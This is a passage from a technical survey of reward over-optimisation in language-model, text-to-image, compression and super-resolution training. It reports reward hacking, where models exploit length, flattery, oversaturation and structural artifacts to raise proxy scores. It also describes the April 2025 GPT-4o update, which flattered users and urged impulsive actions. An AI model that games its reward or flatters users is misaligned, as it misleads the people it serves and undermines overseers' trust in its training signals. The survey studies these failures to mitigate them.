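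The best strength for the limit also varies a lot. With a fixed dataset, loosening the limit eventually hurt the summarisers that Rafailov and colleagues trained. With freshly written stories, Raychev and colleagues got their best results from the weakest penalty they tried, which reached a peak gold rating of over 1,100, compared with under 400 for the strongest. One likely reason for the difference is that when a model trained on fresh answers starts to write something new, the judge scores it. The story runs were also short, so they may have stopped before the peak.

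An ensemble addresses the reward model's errors more directly. Developers fit several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty when the scores disagree. For example, three models might give a good answer 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, and a bad one 5.0, 0.5 and 0.9. The bad answer has the higher average, but its lowest score is 0.5, compared with 1.8 for the good one. Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they share training data. Aouad and colleagues report that such methods can soften over-optimisation. They cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

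### Length and flattery as shortcuts

Overvaluing length is the best-documented mistake that reward models share. Longer answers often contain more information, so people often prefer them, and a reward model can predict many of those choices from length alone. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this by having labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Their summarisers learned to write longer summaries, but length accounted for only about a third of the larger summariser's advantage over imitation training.

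Gao and colleagues mention that their optimised models sometimes wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Sharpening inflates VMAF scores in much the same way.

Small models rely more on length as a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of DPO's implicit reward for the smallest model and under tight KL limits. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but didn't remove the over-optimisation, so length can't be the only shortcut.

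Reward models can also favour flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. People sometimes rate an answer higher because it agrees with them, and it is easier for a model to agree than to be right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes both length and flattery as surface features that accompany high scores without causing good answers. The paper argues that a single score can't capture everything people care about and keeps the features that are easy to measure, which training then amplifies because they are the easiest way to raise the score.

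### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

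The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

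A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, without comparing it with another. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan hasn't seen the franker answer they might have preferred. The rating also mixes the quality of the answer with the user's mood and the difficulty of the question, which cancel out when a person compares two answers to the same prompt. However, such comparisons don't guarantee that people will prefer the franker answer. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, in a kind of test that normally includes side-by-side comparisons, and the results suggested that they liked it.

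Unlike in the gold-model experiments, where the proxy departed from the judgements it was fitted to, the judgements themselves were part of the problem in this episode, since users approved of answers that didn't serve them well. Gao and colleagues had identified this mismatch between labels and what people really want as a second source of over-optimisation, but their set-up couldn't measure it. OpenAI published no curve of quality against training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether stopping earlier would have helped.

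Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company relied on the positive results from user tests. It has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when user tests look good.

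## Text-to-image experiments: reward models without a reference image

A text-to-image model has no reference image to reproduce, so developers train it against a reward model, as they do language models. This method leads to over-optimisation, but the effects are easy to see in images.

### How the reward models work

The score has to depend on the prompt as well as the picture, so researchers start from networks that already connect images with text. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and captions. BLIP extracts features from the image and the prompt, cross-attention combines them, and a small network turns the result into a score. Training minimises the same loss as for a language reward model, over every pair from the annotators' rankings. The model overfitted quickly, and freezing some of BLIP's layers improved it.

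PickScore, by Kirstain and colleagues, and HPS v2 (Human Preference Score), by Wu and colleagues, adapt CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP encodes the prompt and the image as vectors, $e_T$ and $e_x$, and the score is their scaled inner product, $s=c\,e_T\cdot e_x$. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two such scores into a predicted choice. HPS v3, by Ma and colleagues, replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters.

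In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often each model gives the higher score to the image people preferred. They also introduced DiNa-LRM, a reward model built from an image generator's network.

| Reward model | Built on | ImageReward test set | HPD v2 | HPD v3 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.2% | 74.0% | 58.7% | 63.4% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 62.7% | 79.4% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
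| HPS v2 | CLIP | 65.6% | 82.6% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| HPS v3 | Qwen2-VL | 67.0% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 71.0% |
| DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 60.3% | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.4% |

HPS v3 and DiNa-LRM were trained on HPD v3, and their lead of about ten points on that dataset mostly disappears on other benchmarks. On GenAI-Bench, HPS v3 scores only one point higher than the much smaller PickScore.

Ranking whole generators is easier than choosing between two images. Xu and colleagues themselves ranked the output of six generators on 100 prompts, and ImageReward's average scores put the generators in the same order. CLIP's rank correlation with their ranking was 0.60. FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, had a correlation of 0.09.

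### Passing the gradient back

Reward models are differentiable, so backpropagation can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, as it does for LPIPS in a codec. But a diffusion generator makes an image in dozens of denoising steps, and backpropagating through all of them takes a lot of memory.

Xu and colleagues' answer was ReFL (reward feedback learning). They noticed that ImageReward's scores for unfinished pictures are uninformative at first, but distinguish good pictures from bad after about 30 of 40 steps. ReFL therefore runs the generator to a random late step without tracking gradients. It then predicts the finished picture in one jump, scores it, and passes the gradient back through that jump alone. In their human evaluation, ReFL did better than methods that reweight or augment the training data.

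DRaFT, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates the image normally and then passes the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps. A variant, DRaFT-K, uses less computation because it passes the gradient back through only the last $K$ steps, sometimes as few as two.

### Learning from the score alone

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable, which requires knowing their probability. Xu and colleagues objected that a diffusion model gives no probability for a finished image. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), also from 2023, avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step includes random noise, so the next partial image follows a normal distribution whose density is easy to calculate. Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring images.

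DDPO needs only the score, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. In one of its experiments, a vision-language model wrote a caption for each generated image, and the reward was the caption's similarity to the prompt.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, which normally follows a fixed path from the initial noise to the picture. Flow-GRPO (2025) adds randomness to the path so that its steps have probabilities. For each prompt it generates a group of $G$ images and converts their rewards $R_i$ into advantages:

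$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes the steps that led to images with a positive advantage more probable and the other steps less probable. A cap limits how much one update can change a step's probability, which keeps training stable. Developers can also add a KL penalty.

Subtracting the mean removes the unknown constant that each prompt adds to a reward model's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise, as it can for language models. For example, rewards of 20, 21, 22 and 25 and rewards of 22.00, 22.01, 22.02 and 22.05 both become advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

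### Does access to the gradient make reward hacking worse?

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this claim to a 2024 paper on large-scale reinforcement learning for diffusion models, which proposed it as a hypothesis. It is plausible because the gradient gives the combination of pixel changes that raises the score fastest, whereas a random change of the same size typically moves the score by only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the change along the gradient moves the score nearly 900 times as much. Attacks on LPIPS also used gradients to change its distances without visibly changing the image. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this weakness by taking the gradient from a more robust version of the reward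 model.

Some support comes from methods that keep the generator fixed and search for initial noise that leads to a high-scoring picture. Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, argue that gradient-guided searches often raise the score through barely perceptible high-frequency patterns that damage textures. Their search uses no gradients and changes only the coarse, low-frequency part of the noise. They credit the low-frequency restriction with preventing the damage, so their method doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

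In theory, the two kinds of training lead to the same result. Both raise the average reward, and reinforcement learning uses many samples to estimate roughly the same update direction that backpropagation calculates, with much more noise. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that without any restriction, the best solution is to produce a single top-scoring image for each prompt, and describes both kinds of training as vulnerable to this outcome. The proof holds even for a perfect reward model, which would give users an excellent image for each prompt, but the same one every time.

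Withholding the reward model's gradient doesn't prevent reward hacking. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, had people compare Stable Diffusion 3 before and after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore, and image quality was worse after training. Liu and colleagues used DiNa-LRM to train the same generator with ReFL, which uses the gradient, and with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, which doesn't. During 150 steps of ReFL, a held-out PickScore rose along with the training score. In the longer Flow-GRPO run, they found clear signs of reward hacking by step 780. The runs differed too much in length to show which method is riskier. A fair test would train one generator both ways to the same score and ask people to compare the images. Until someone does that, the most likely answer is that both methods lead to reward hacking, but using the gradient leads to it faster.

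### Bright colours and bent tennis rackets

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, on different rewards for about 3,000 steps each. When the reward was HPS, both HPS and a separate aesthetic score rose, but scores for showing the right objects in the right arrangement fell. The images became vivid and oversaturated, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. When the reward came from Grounding DINO, an object detector, the requested objects became easier to detect, but the scenes became plainer and the aesthetic scores fell.

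All the rewards Hong and colleagues tried led to structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove them, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing artifacts for the same prompt. If a reward model gives both images in a pair the same score, it counts as half right.

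| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward, a vision-language model | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic score did slightly worse. The detector's many ties make sense, since a warped racket is still recognisable.

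Hong and colleagues introduced ArtifactReward, which scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. Its lead in the table is unsurprising, because none of the other scores was designed to detect such artifacts.

On one benchmark judged by GPT-4o, training on HPS raised the realism score of the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered that of the seven-billion-parameter version from 0.55 to 0.47. Apparently, a reward that ignores structure can still improve a weak generator, because its images have many other faults to fix.

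### Unrequested people and a drift towards illustration

Liu and colleagues found different faults late in their Flow-GRPO run. The generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't include any, and it drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't specify a photograph. They noticed that the reward model tended to score images with people higher. This shortcut resembles one in language models, where reward models tend to score longer responses higher.

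DiNa-LRM also tended to score an attractive image with small departures from the prompt above a plainer, more faithful one. Its training data, HPD v3, builds on HPD v2, whose written guidance gave raters a similar priority. The reward model may have reproduced that priority, which training then exaggerated, rather than made an error in fitting.

Rewards that check a single property have narrower side effects. Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 to render written words correctly, using a text-recognition program as the reward. Accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but people found the resulting images less attractive than the original model's.

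### Leaving the distribution of natural images

Han, Liao and colleagues argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) that a root cause of reward hacking is that training moves the generator off the manifold, the set of images it learned to produce. In theory, KL-penalised training can't do this, because the optimum multiplies each image's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so zero probabilities stay zero.

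Practical training methods don't inherit this guarantee. Han and colleagues studied FlowDPO, a version of DPO for flow-matching models. Since the probability of a finished image is too expensive to calculate, FlowDPO uses the model's prediction error on that image instead. Let $\Delta_w$ be the change in this error since the start of training for the preferred image, and $\Delta_l$ the change for the rejected one. The loss is

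$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)$$

The loss falls when the model gets better at predicting the preferred image, but also when it gets worse at predicting the rejected one. The loss doesn't limit how much worse the model can get, or specify what it should produce instead. DPO for language has a similar problem.

Han and colleagues demonstrated the effect with points on a curved surface in three dimensions. The surface represents natural images, and two bumps on it represent the images people prefer. They trained a small generator in several ways and drew 10,000 points from each trained version. The first column of figures gives the number of points above, below or on the bumps.

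| Training method | Points in the preferred regions | Points close to the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, $\beta=1$ | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta=100$ | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta=1$, with KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% |
| Imitating preferred examples only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO | 92.7% | 92.2% |

With a loose limit, FlowDPO moved almost every point to the preferred regions but left none near the surface. To fix this, Han and colleagues propose ThermoDPO, which adds a term that ties the model to the preferred examples. Training the model only to imitate those examples did nearly as well, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from pushing the model away from rejected ones.

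This explains warped rackets and merged bodies better than the other faults. An anime drawing or a street with an extra pedestrian is a normal output for these generators, so a model can drift towards such pictures without leaving the manifold. Han and colleagues also used only DPO on a fixed set of pairs, not reinforcement learning on a reward model.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Liu and colleagues report that KL penalties and limits on update size delay reward hacking, but these measures can also greatly reduce the gain in reward. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, Flow-GRPO raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82 without a KL penalty but only to 21.84 with one, so the penalty removed almost nine tenths of the gain. They add that a weak penalty fails to prevent hacking, which makes the right strength hard to find. This comparison used scores and sample pictures, not votes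 from raters.

Han and colleagues found a better trade-off when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to render text. FlowDPO alone raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered HPS v3 from 8.68 to 6.83. Adding a KL penalty raised the text score to 0.92 and kept HPS v3 close to its original value, at 8.58. However, they still saw noticeable damage in the images, so the stable HPS v3 score was misleading. ThermoDPO reached a text score of 0.87 and an HPS v3 score of 9.46. In a small human evaluation on 30 prompts, people generally preferred ThermoDPO's images to those of the rival methods for visual quality, while its text accuracy was competitive.

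The best human evidence on early stopping comes from *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with DRaFT in several ways and used the best checkpoint from each run, which amounts to stopping before the collapse. Ten annotators then compared images from these checkpoints with images from the team's own method. Every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/93, which suggests about 93 comparisons per competing method.

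| Rival | Preference for Ba and colleagues' method |
|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 76.3% |
| Trained on HPS alone | 74.2% |
| Trained on HP alone | 61.3% |
| Trained on a weighted sum of four rewards | 79.6% |

HP is a newer reward model from some of the same researchers. The annotators didn't compare the rivals with one another, but we can estimate those preferences with the Bradley–Terry model. By this estimate, people would choose images from the HP-trained generator over the untrained one's about 67% of the time. The figure is 53% for HPS and 45% for the weighted sum, neither clearly different from an even split. Early stopping thus seems to have prevented serious damage from HPS, but training with HPS seems to have brought little benefit.

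### Combining several rewards

A picture that scores well on one reward because of that reward's errors may score badly on another, so combining rewards should help. Ba and colleagues found that 400 steps of training on CLIP alone raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Training on HPS alone raised HPS for 88% of images but raised all four of their rewards for only 8%.

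Simple combinations of rewards have given disappointing results so far. Hong and colleagues found that using HPS and the object detector together gave steadier progress than using either alone, but the images were still oversaturated and full of artifacts. In Ba and colleagues' study, the weighted sum was the competing method that lost most often.

Ba and colleagues blame weak reward models and a shared target. In their tests, CLIP predicted people's choices 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, compared with 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. ICT, HP and one of the two test datasets come from the same 2025 paper, which may inflate their scores. During training, GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the procedure drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images.

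They argue that the usual loss, a constant minus the weighted rewards, treats all prompts alike, even though some allow much higher rewards than others. As a result, training keeps pushing for higher rewards on prompts whose images can no longer genuinely improve. The constant doesn't cause this, because it drops out of the gradient. Their method first generates 50 images per prompt and keeps those that no other image beats across the rewards, known as the Pareto front. Training then moves new images' rewards towards these. At this stage, the target is always a combination of scores that the untrained generator has already reached with an actual image.

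### Updating the reward during training

Mao and colleagues update the reward model instead of restraining the generator. They noticed that PickScore often gives low scores to high-quality images, so they collected eight example images per prompt from Qwen-Image, a newer generator. When the trained generator's images start to score higher on average than the examples, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network to distinguish the examples, treated as good, from the generator's images. This makes the reward model a discriminator, like the one behind the adversarial term in a codec's loss.

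Twelve expert evaluators compared the results on 100 prompts for each reward. The updated reward led to almost the same final PickScore as the fixed one (22.78 against 22.82), but the evaluators preferred the updated reward's images for quality 70.0% of the time. These images also won 72.6% of comparisons with untrained Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics but lost on quality, so updating reduced PickScore's bias but did not remove it.

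Their most successful reward replaced PickScore with DINO, a vision network pretrained without labels, and a small classifier that learns to distinguish the example images from the generator's output. The classifier uses both the whole image and random patches. Evaluators preferred the model trained with this reward to the untrained model on aesthetics, quality and fit to the prompt, with 72.4% on aesthetics. It also won 93.5% of quality comparisons against Flow-GRPO with a fixed PickScore.

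Some of this gain must come from Qwen-Image, since the classifier rewards resemblance to a stronger generator's pictures. But the evaluators preferred the reinforcement-learning version to Stable Diffusion 3 fine-tuned on the example images more than 70% of the time, on both aesthetics and quality. The DINO reward uses no human choices between images, although such choices may have shaped Qwen-Image.

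## Preference training for compression and super-resolution

Researchers have recently started to train image codecs and super-resolution models with the preference methods developed for chatbots and image generators. Unlike a text-to-image generator, a codec has an original photograph to match, and a super-resolution model has at least the low-resolution version. The experiments give some idea of whether having such a reference image limits reward hacking.

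### Decoding the same file twice

Sargent and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the vision-language model judge described earlier, to train a codec called VLIC. The encoder always turns a given photograph into the same code, but the decoder is a diffusion model that starts from random noise. Decoding the same code twice therefore gives two slightly different pictures, much as a chatbot gives two answers to one prompt. Both pictures use the same number of bits, so they can be compared on quality alone.

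They first trained the codec conventionally for a million steps, with LPIPS in the loss. Preference training then added 8,000 steps, using pairs made as follows:

1. The decoder produces two pictures, A and B, from one code.
2. The judge receives the original, A and B, writes out its reasoning, and gives a rating from −5 (A is much closer to the original) to +5 (B is much closer).
3. A second query presents the pictures in the opposite order, and the two ratings together produce one vote.
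4. Two more random seeds repeat the process, for three votes in total.
5. The pair goes into the training data only if LPIPS favours the same picture as the votes.

Rating each pair in both orders removes a common position bias. If the judge answers +2 both times, it has favoured whichever picture came second, and the two ratings cancel. The query's wording also sets the judge's priorities, as written rules do for human raters, by defining a distortion that changes an image's meaning as worse than one that changes its texture.

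The LPIPS check makes the labels more reliable. If the judge and LPIPS were each right 70% of the time and made mistakes independently, they would agree on 58% of pairs and be right about 84% of those. In practice their mistakes probably overlap, so the benefit is smaller. The check also prevents the judge from ever reversing an LPIPS ranking. The codec therefore learns nothing where the two consistently conflict, but it can still learn about faults that LPIPS misses, because the judge removes pairs in which LPIPS happened to favour the faulty picture.

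### DPO for a diffusion decoder

Like FlowDPO, Diffusion DPO uses the model's prediction error in place of the finished picture's probability. It adds random noise $\epsilon^w$ to the preferred picture to get a noisy version $\hat x^w_t$, where $t$ is the noise level. The network then predicts the noise from the noisy picture and the code of the original $x$. The change in its error since the start of preference training is

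$$\Delta^w=\lVert\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(\hat x^w_t,x,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon^w-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(\hat x^w_t,x,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network in training and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting network. With $\Delta^l$ for the same quantity on the rejected picture, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\omega_t(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)\big)$$

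averaged over pairs and noise levels. The factor $\omega_t$ weights the noise levels, and $\beta$ has the same role as in ordinary DPO. The table works through some invented errors with $\beta\omega_t=20$.

| State of the network | Error on preferred picture | Error on rejected picture | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Better on one, worse on the other | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
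| Worse on both | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The last two rows have the same loss because only the difference between the errors counts. This is the weakness that Han and colleagues blamed for generators drifting away from natural images. VLIC counters it by adding the ordinary training loss, which measures how well the network reconstructs the original photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda_{\text{Flow}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Flow}}$$

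With this term, Sargent and colleagues could train for longer before the codec diverged. The original image thus constrains VLIC through both the judge's comparisons and this loss.

Every 250 steps, they replaced the pairs with about 2,560 new ones from the current codec, which worked better than using a fixed set. The whole run used about 82,000 pairs and, at six queries per pair, about 490,000 queries, which is almost the same as the number of human judgements in BAPPS.

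### How reliable is the judge?

Besides BAPPS, Sargent and colleagues tested the judge on 5,401 sets of compressed images, each rated by at least three people.

| | BAPPS | Compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| LPIPS | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| Judge | 69.4% | 83.8% |

On the compressed images, LPIPS was far more accurate than the judge, and both scored higher than a single person. Sargent and colleagues explain that these images were very close to the originals, which made individual human judgements noisy. The scoring method probably also contributes to the gap between the metrics and a single person. If two people agree 72% of the time, no metric can match more than about 83% of individual votes, so the 92.3% is presumably agreement with the raters' combined verdict.

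Neither test contains the kind of pair used in training. The compressed images came from different codecs, whereas each training pair consists of two decodings of one file, which should be harder to tell apart. The judge has trouble with pairs this similar. In one example with two similar reconstructions, its output praised the detail and colour of whichever picture came second.

In the paper's supplement, Sargent and colleagues measure this inconsistency on BAPPS for another model, GPT 5.1, and estimate that two of its ratings of the same pair agree 73% of the time. They calculated this from five ratings per pair, using the formula applied to human raters on BAPPS, which counts each rating as matching itself. Without those self-matches the figure is about 66%, so the model's ratings agree with each other about as often as two people's do.

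Newer models don't always judge image quality better. On BAPPS, GPT 5 Mini matched people's choices 71% of the time, while the newer GPT 5.1 matched them 68% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67% in the same comparison, with 83% on traditional distortions such as blur but only 58% on colourisation. These models all date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### How much the judge added

To isolate the judge's contribution, Sargent and colleagues also trained VLIC on preferences from LPIPS alone. They collected 15,705 human comparisons of compressed everyday photographs and converted them into Elo ratings. A lead of $D$ points corresponds to a win rate of

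$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

| Bits per pixel | LPIPS alone | Judge and LPIPS | Lead | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 838 | 858 | 20 | 52.9% |
| 0.21 | 1,103 | 1,112 | 9 | 51.3% |

The paper calls this a noticeable boost, but at the smaller file size a viewer would choose the version trained with the judge in about 53 of 100 comparisons. The difference may also be partly chance. If the comparisons covered the study's nine codec settings evenly, the standard error of each lead is very roughly 10 points, so the second gain is no larger than its likely error. The gain is smaller at the larger file size, which makes sense because the two decodings are more alike there and the judge is noisier.

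The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, used only automatic scores. FD-DINO and FID both compare whole sets of images, and lower scores are better.

| Version | FD-DINO | FID | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.8 | 2.31 | 0.278 | 21.68 |
| Judge without the LPIPS check | 67.7 | 2.10 | 0.280 | 21.29 |
| Judge with a single seed | 68.4 | 2.15 | 0.280 | 21.53 |
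| No preference training | 82.3 | 2.40 | 0.300 | 21.27 |

Preference training improved every score, and the details of the judging mattered much less. Removing the LPIPS check lowered PSNR by about 0.4 decibels but improved FID. The judge and LPIPS therefore seem largely interchangeable as sources of preferences. The study includes no human ratings of the codec before preference training, so how much this training benefits viewers is unknown.

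On everyday photographs, VLIC had an Elo rating of 1,113 at 0.20 bits per pixel, while HiFiC, the adversarial codec from 2020, needed 0.40 bits to reach 1,104. On one set of high-resolution photographs, the two performed equally well at about the same file size. VLIC has over five times as many parameters as HiFiC and takes 0.76 seconds to decode an image, compared with 0.02 seconds for HiFiC. The codecs differ in so many ways that these results are weak evidence about the effect of preference training itself.

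### Scoring an enlargement against the small picture

Super-resolution is less constrained. Enlarging an image fourfold in each dimension produces 16 output pixels for every input pixel, so many different pictures shrink to the same input. The original photograph is available in training, but it isn't always the best target, because people have sometimes preferred a program's output.

RefReward-SR, by Song and colleagues, therefore scores an enlargement against the small picture. They started with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters, and trained it on the human rankings in RefSR-18K. The model sees the small picture and one enlargement, then writes its reasoning and a score. It does this several times for each enlargement, which gives scores $q_k$ with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that people prefer enlargement $i$ to $j$ is

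$$p_k(i,j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q_k(i)-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2+\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant. This is Thurstone's law with a separate amount of noise for each picture, which Case V leaves out. If people did prefer $i$, the score earns a reward of $\sqrt{p_k}$, averaged over the other enlargements in the group. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward scores more probable.

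People tend to look at the whole picture and then at its main objects, so the method also scores up to four crops and averages all the scores, weighted by area. The crops raised agreement with people from 83.6% to 85.0%, and from 78.1% to 80.2% on the test set with two unfamiliar programs. Skipping the written reasoning after training lowered agreement by only 0.1 and 0.4 points, so Song and colleagues left it out when they used the model as a reward.

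General-purpose judges did badly on this task. Gemini 3 Pro matched people's judgements 58.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 52.5%, compared with 62.5% for LPIPS. This was partly because they scored each enlargement separately and often gave several the same score, which counted as an error unless people had also ranked them equal. VLIC's judge avoids much of this problem because it is given both pictures at once.

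Song and colleagues then trained C-FLUX, an existing super-resolution model, with group-based reinforcement learning like that in Flow-GRPO. For an enlargement $y$ of a small picture $x_{\text{LR}}$ with original $y_{\text{GT}}$, the reward was

$$R=R_{\text{Ref}}(y,x_{\text{LR}})-\text{LPIPS}(y,y_{\text{GT}})+\text{DeQA}(y)$$

DeQA-Score is a no-reference measure from a vision-language model trained on people's quality ratings, so the reward has one term that uses the small picture, one that uses the original and one that uses neither.

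Fifteen volunteers compared the new model's results with those of four other models on 20 images. Averaged over all opponents, the new model won 72.7% of its comparisons, C-FLUX won 60.2%, and a version of C-FLUX trained with DPO on a mixture of automatic scores won 67.1%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and assuming the other two models were equally good, these rates imply that people would prefer the new model to C-FLUX about 62% of the time and to the DPO version about 56% of the time. With so few images, the lead over the DPO version is uncertain.

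The LPIPS term kept the output close to the original. Without it, the LPIPS distance rose from 0.320 to 0.403, well above C-FLUX's 0.338 before training, but all six no-reference scores were higher than with the full reward. Song and colleagues saw invented details that departed further from the small picture, even though RefReward-SR was still part of the reward. Removing RefReward-SR instead of LPIPS raised five of the six no-reference scores, but objects became twisted or changed their meaning. Song and colleagues judged these faults by eye and didn't ask the volunteers to rate the ablated versions.

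### Faithful or attractive

A single reward sets one level of acceptable invented detail. In *FoA-SR*, Algarni and Ju (2026) avoid choosing one level by training two versions of one super-resolution model. They generated four enlargements of each of 500 small pictures and ranked them in two ways. The faithful ranking combines PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, all measured against the original. The aesthetic ranking averages four no-reference scores. They used the best and worst enlargements in each ranking as the preferred and rejected pictures for DPO.

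The two rankings had different winners for 78.4% of the pictures, which Algarni and Ju take as evidence that faithful and attractive restoration are different goals. Two unrelated rankings of four enlargements would have different winners 75% of the time, and the rank correlation here was −0.03. Among these enlargements, knowing which was most faithful was therefore almost no help in predicting which was most attractive.

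They tested the trained versions on RealSR, a set of real photographs taken at two resolutions. MUSIQ is one of the no-reference scores, and higher is better.

| Version | PSNR | LPIPS | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 22.7 | 0.279 | 69.5 |
| Faithful | 24.9 | 0.250 | 66.6 |
| Aesthetic | 20.9 | 0.404 | 73.1 |
| Equal mixture of both rewards | 22.6 | 0.325 | 72.7 |

Weighting the rewards equally can still favour attractive pictures over faithful ones. The equal mixture achieved almost 90% of the aesthetic version's gain in MUSIQ, but its LPIPS distance was worse after training than before.

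No people rated these images, which Algarni and Ju acknowledge as a limitation. "Aesthetic" here means high scores on four metrics, so viewers may not find the pictures attractive. They recommend the faithful version for faces, text, documents and scientific images, where an invented detail could mislead.

### Restoration with and without the original

Two projects on repairing damaged photographs differ mainly in whether the reward uses the undamaged original. *IRPO* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the ImageReward team) uses it heavily. It starts from AdaIR, a network that always gives the same output for the same input, and adds small components that randomly vary the network's internal settings. This gives four candidate repairs per photograph for reinforcement learning to compare. Training used only the 30% of photographs that AdaIR had repaired worst.

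The main part of the reward combines PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and two other measures. Another part is a 1-to-5 score from a vision-language model given the damaged photograph, the repair and the original. The rest checks properties specific to the damage. An ordinary pixel loss also moves the best candidate towards the original.

Average PSNR rose from 30.2 to 31.1 decibels on five kinds of damage, and from 20.3 to 23.7 on datasets from outside the training data. On the five kinds, the gain was 0.63 decibels with only the main part of the reward and 0.30 with only the judge. For haze removal, Xu and colleagues tried several weights. PSNR was 32.31 with a weight of 0.1 on the judge and 0.6 on the main part. With 0.4 on the judge and 0.3 on the main part, it was 31.45, which is below AdaIR's 31.80 before this training. Since the main part of the reward includes PSNR, the lower PSNR doesn't show that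 viewers would like the second version less, and the paper has no human ratings.

One of the damage-specific checks shows how a reward computed without the original image can go wrong. Rain streaks mostly run in one direction, so the rain-removal reward is highest when horizontal and vertical edges are equally strong. A perfect repair of a photograph of vertical railings would therefore score badly. The pixel loss limits the harm by penalising a network that weakens the railings.

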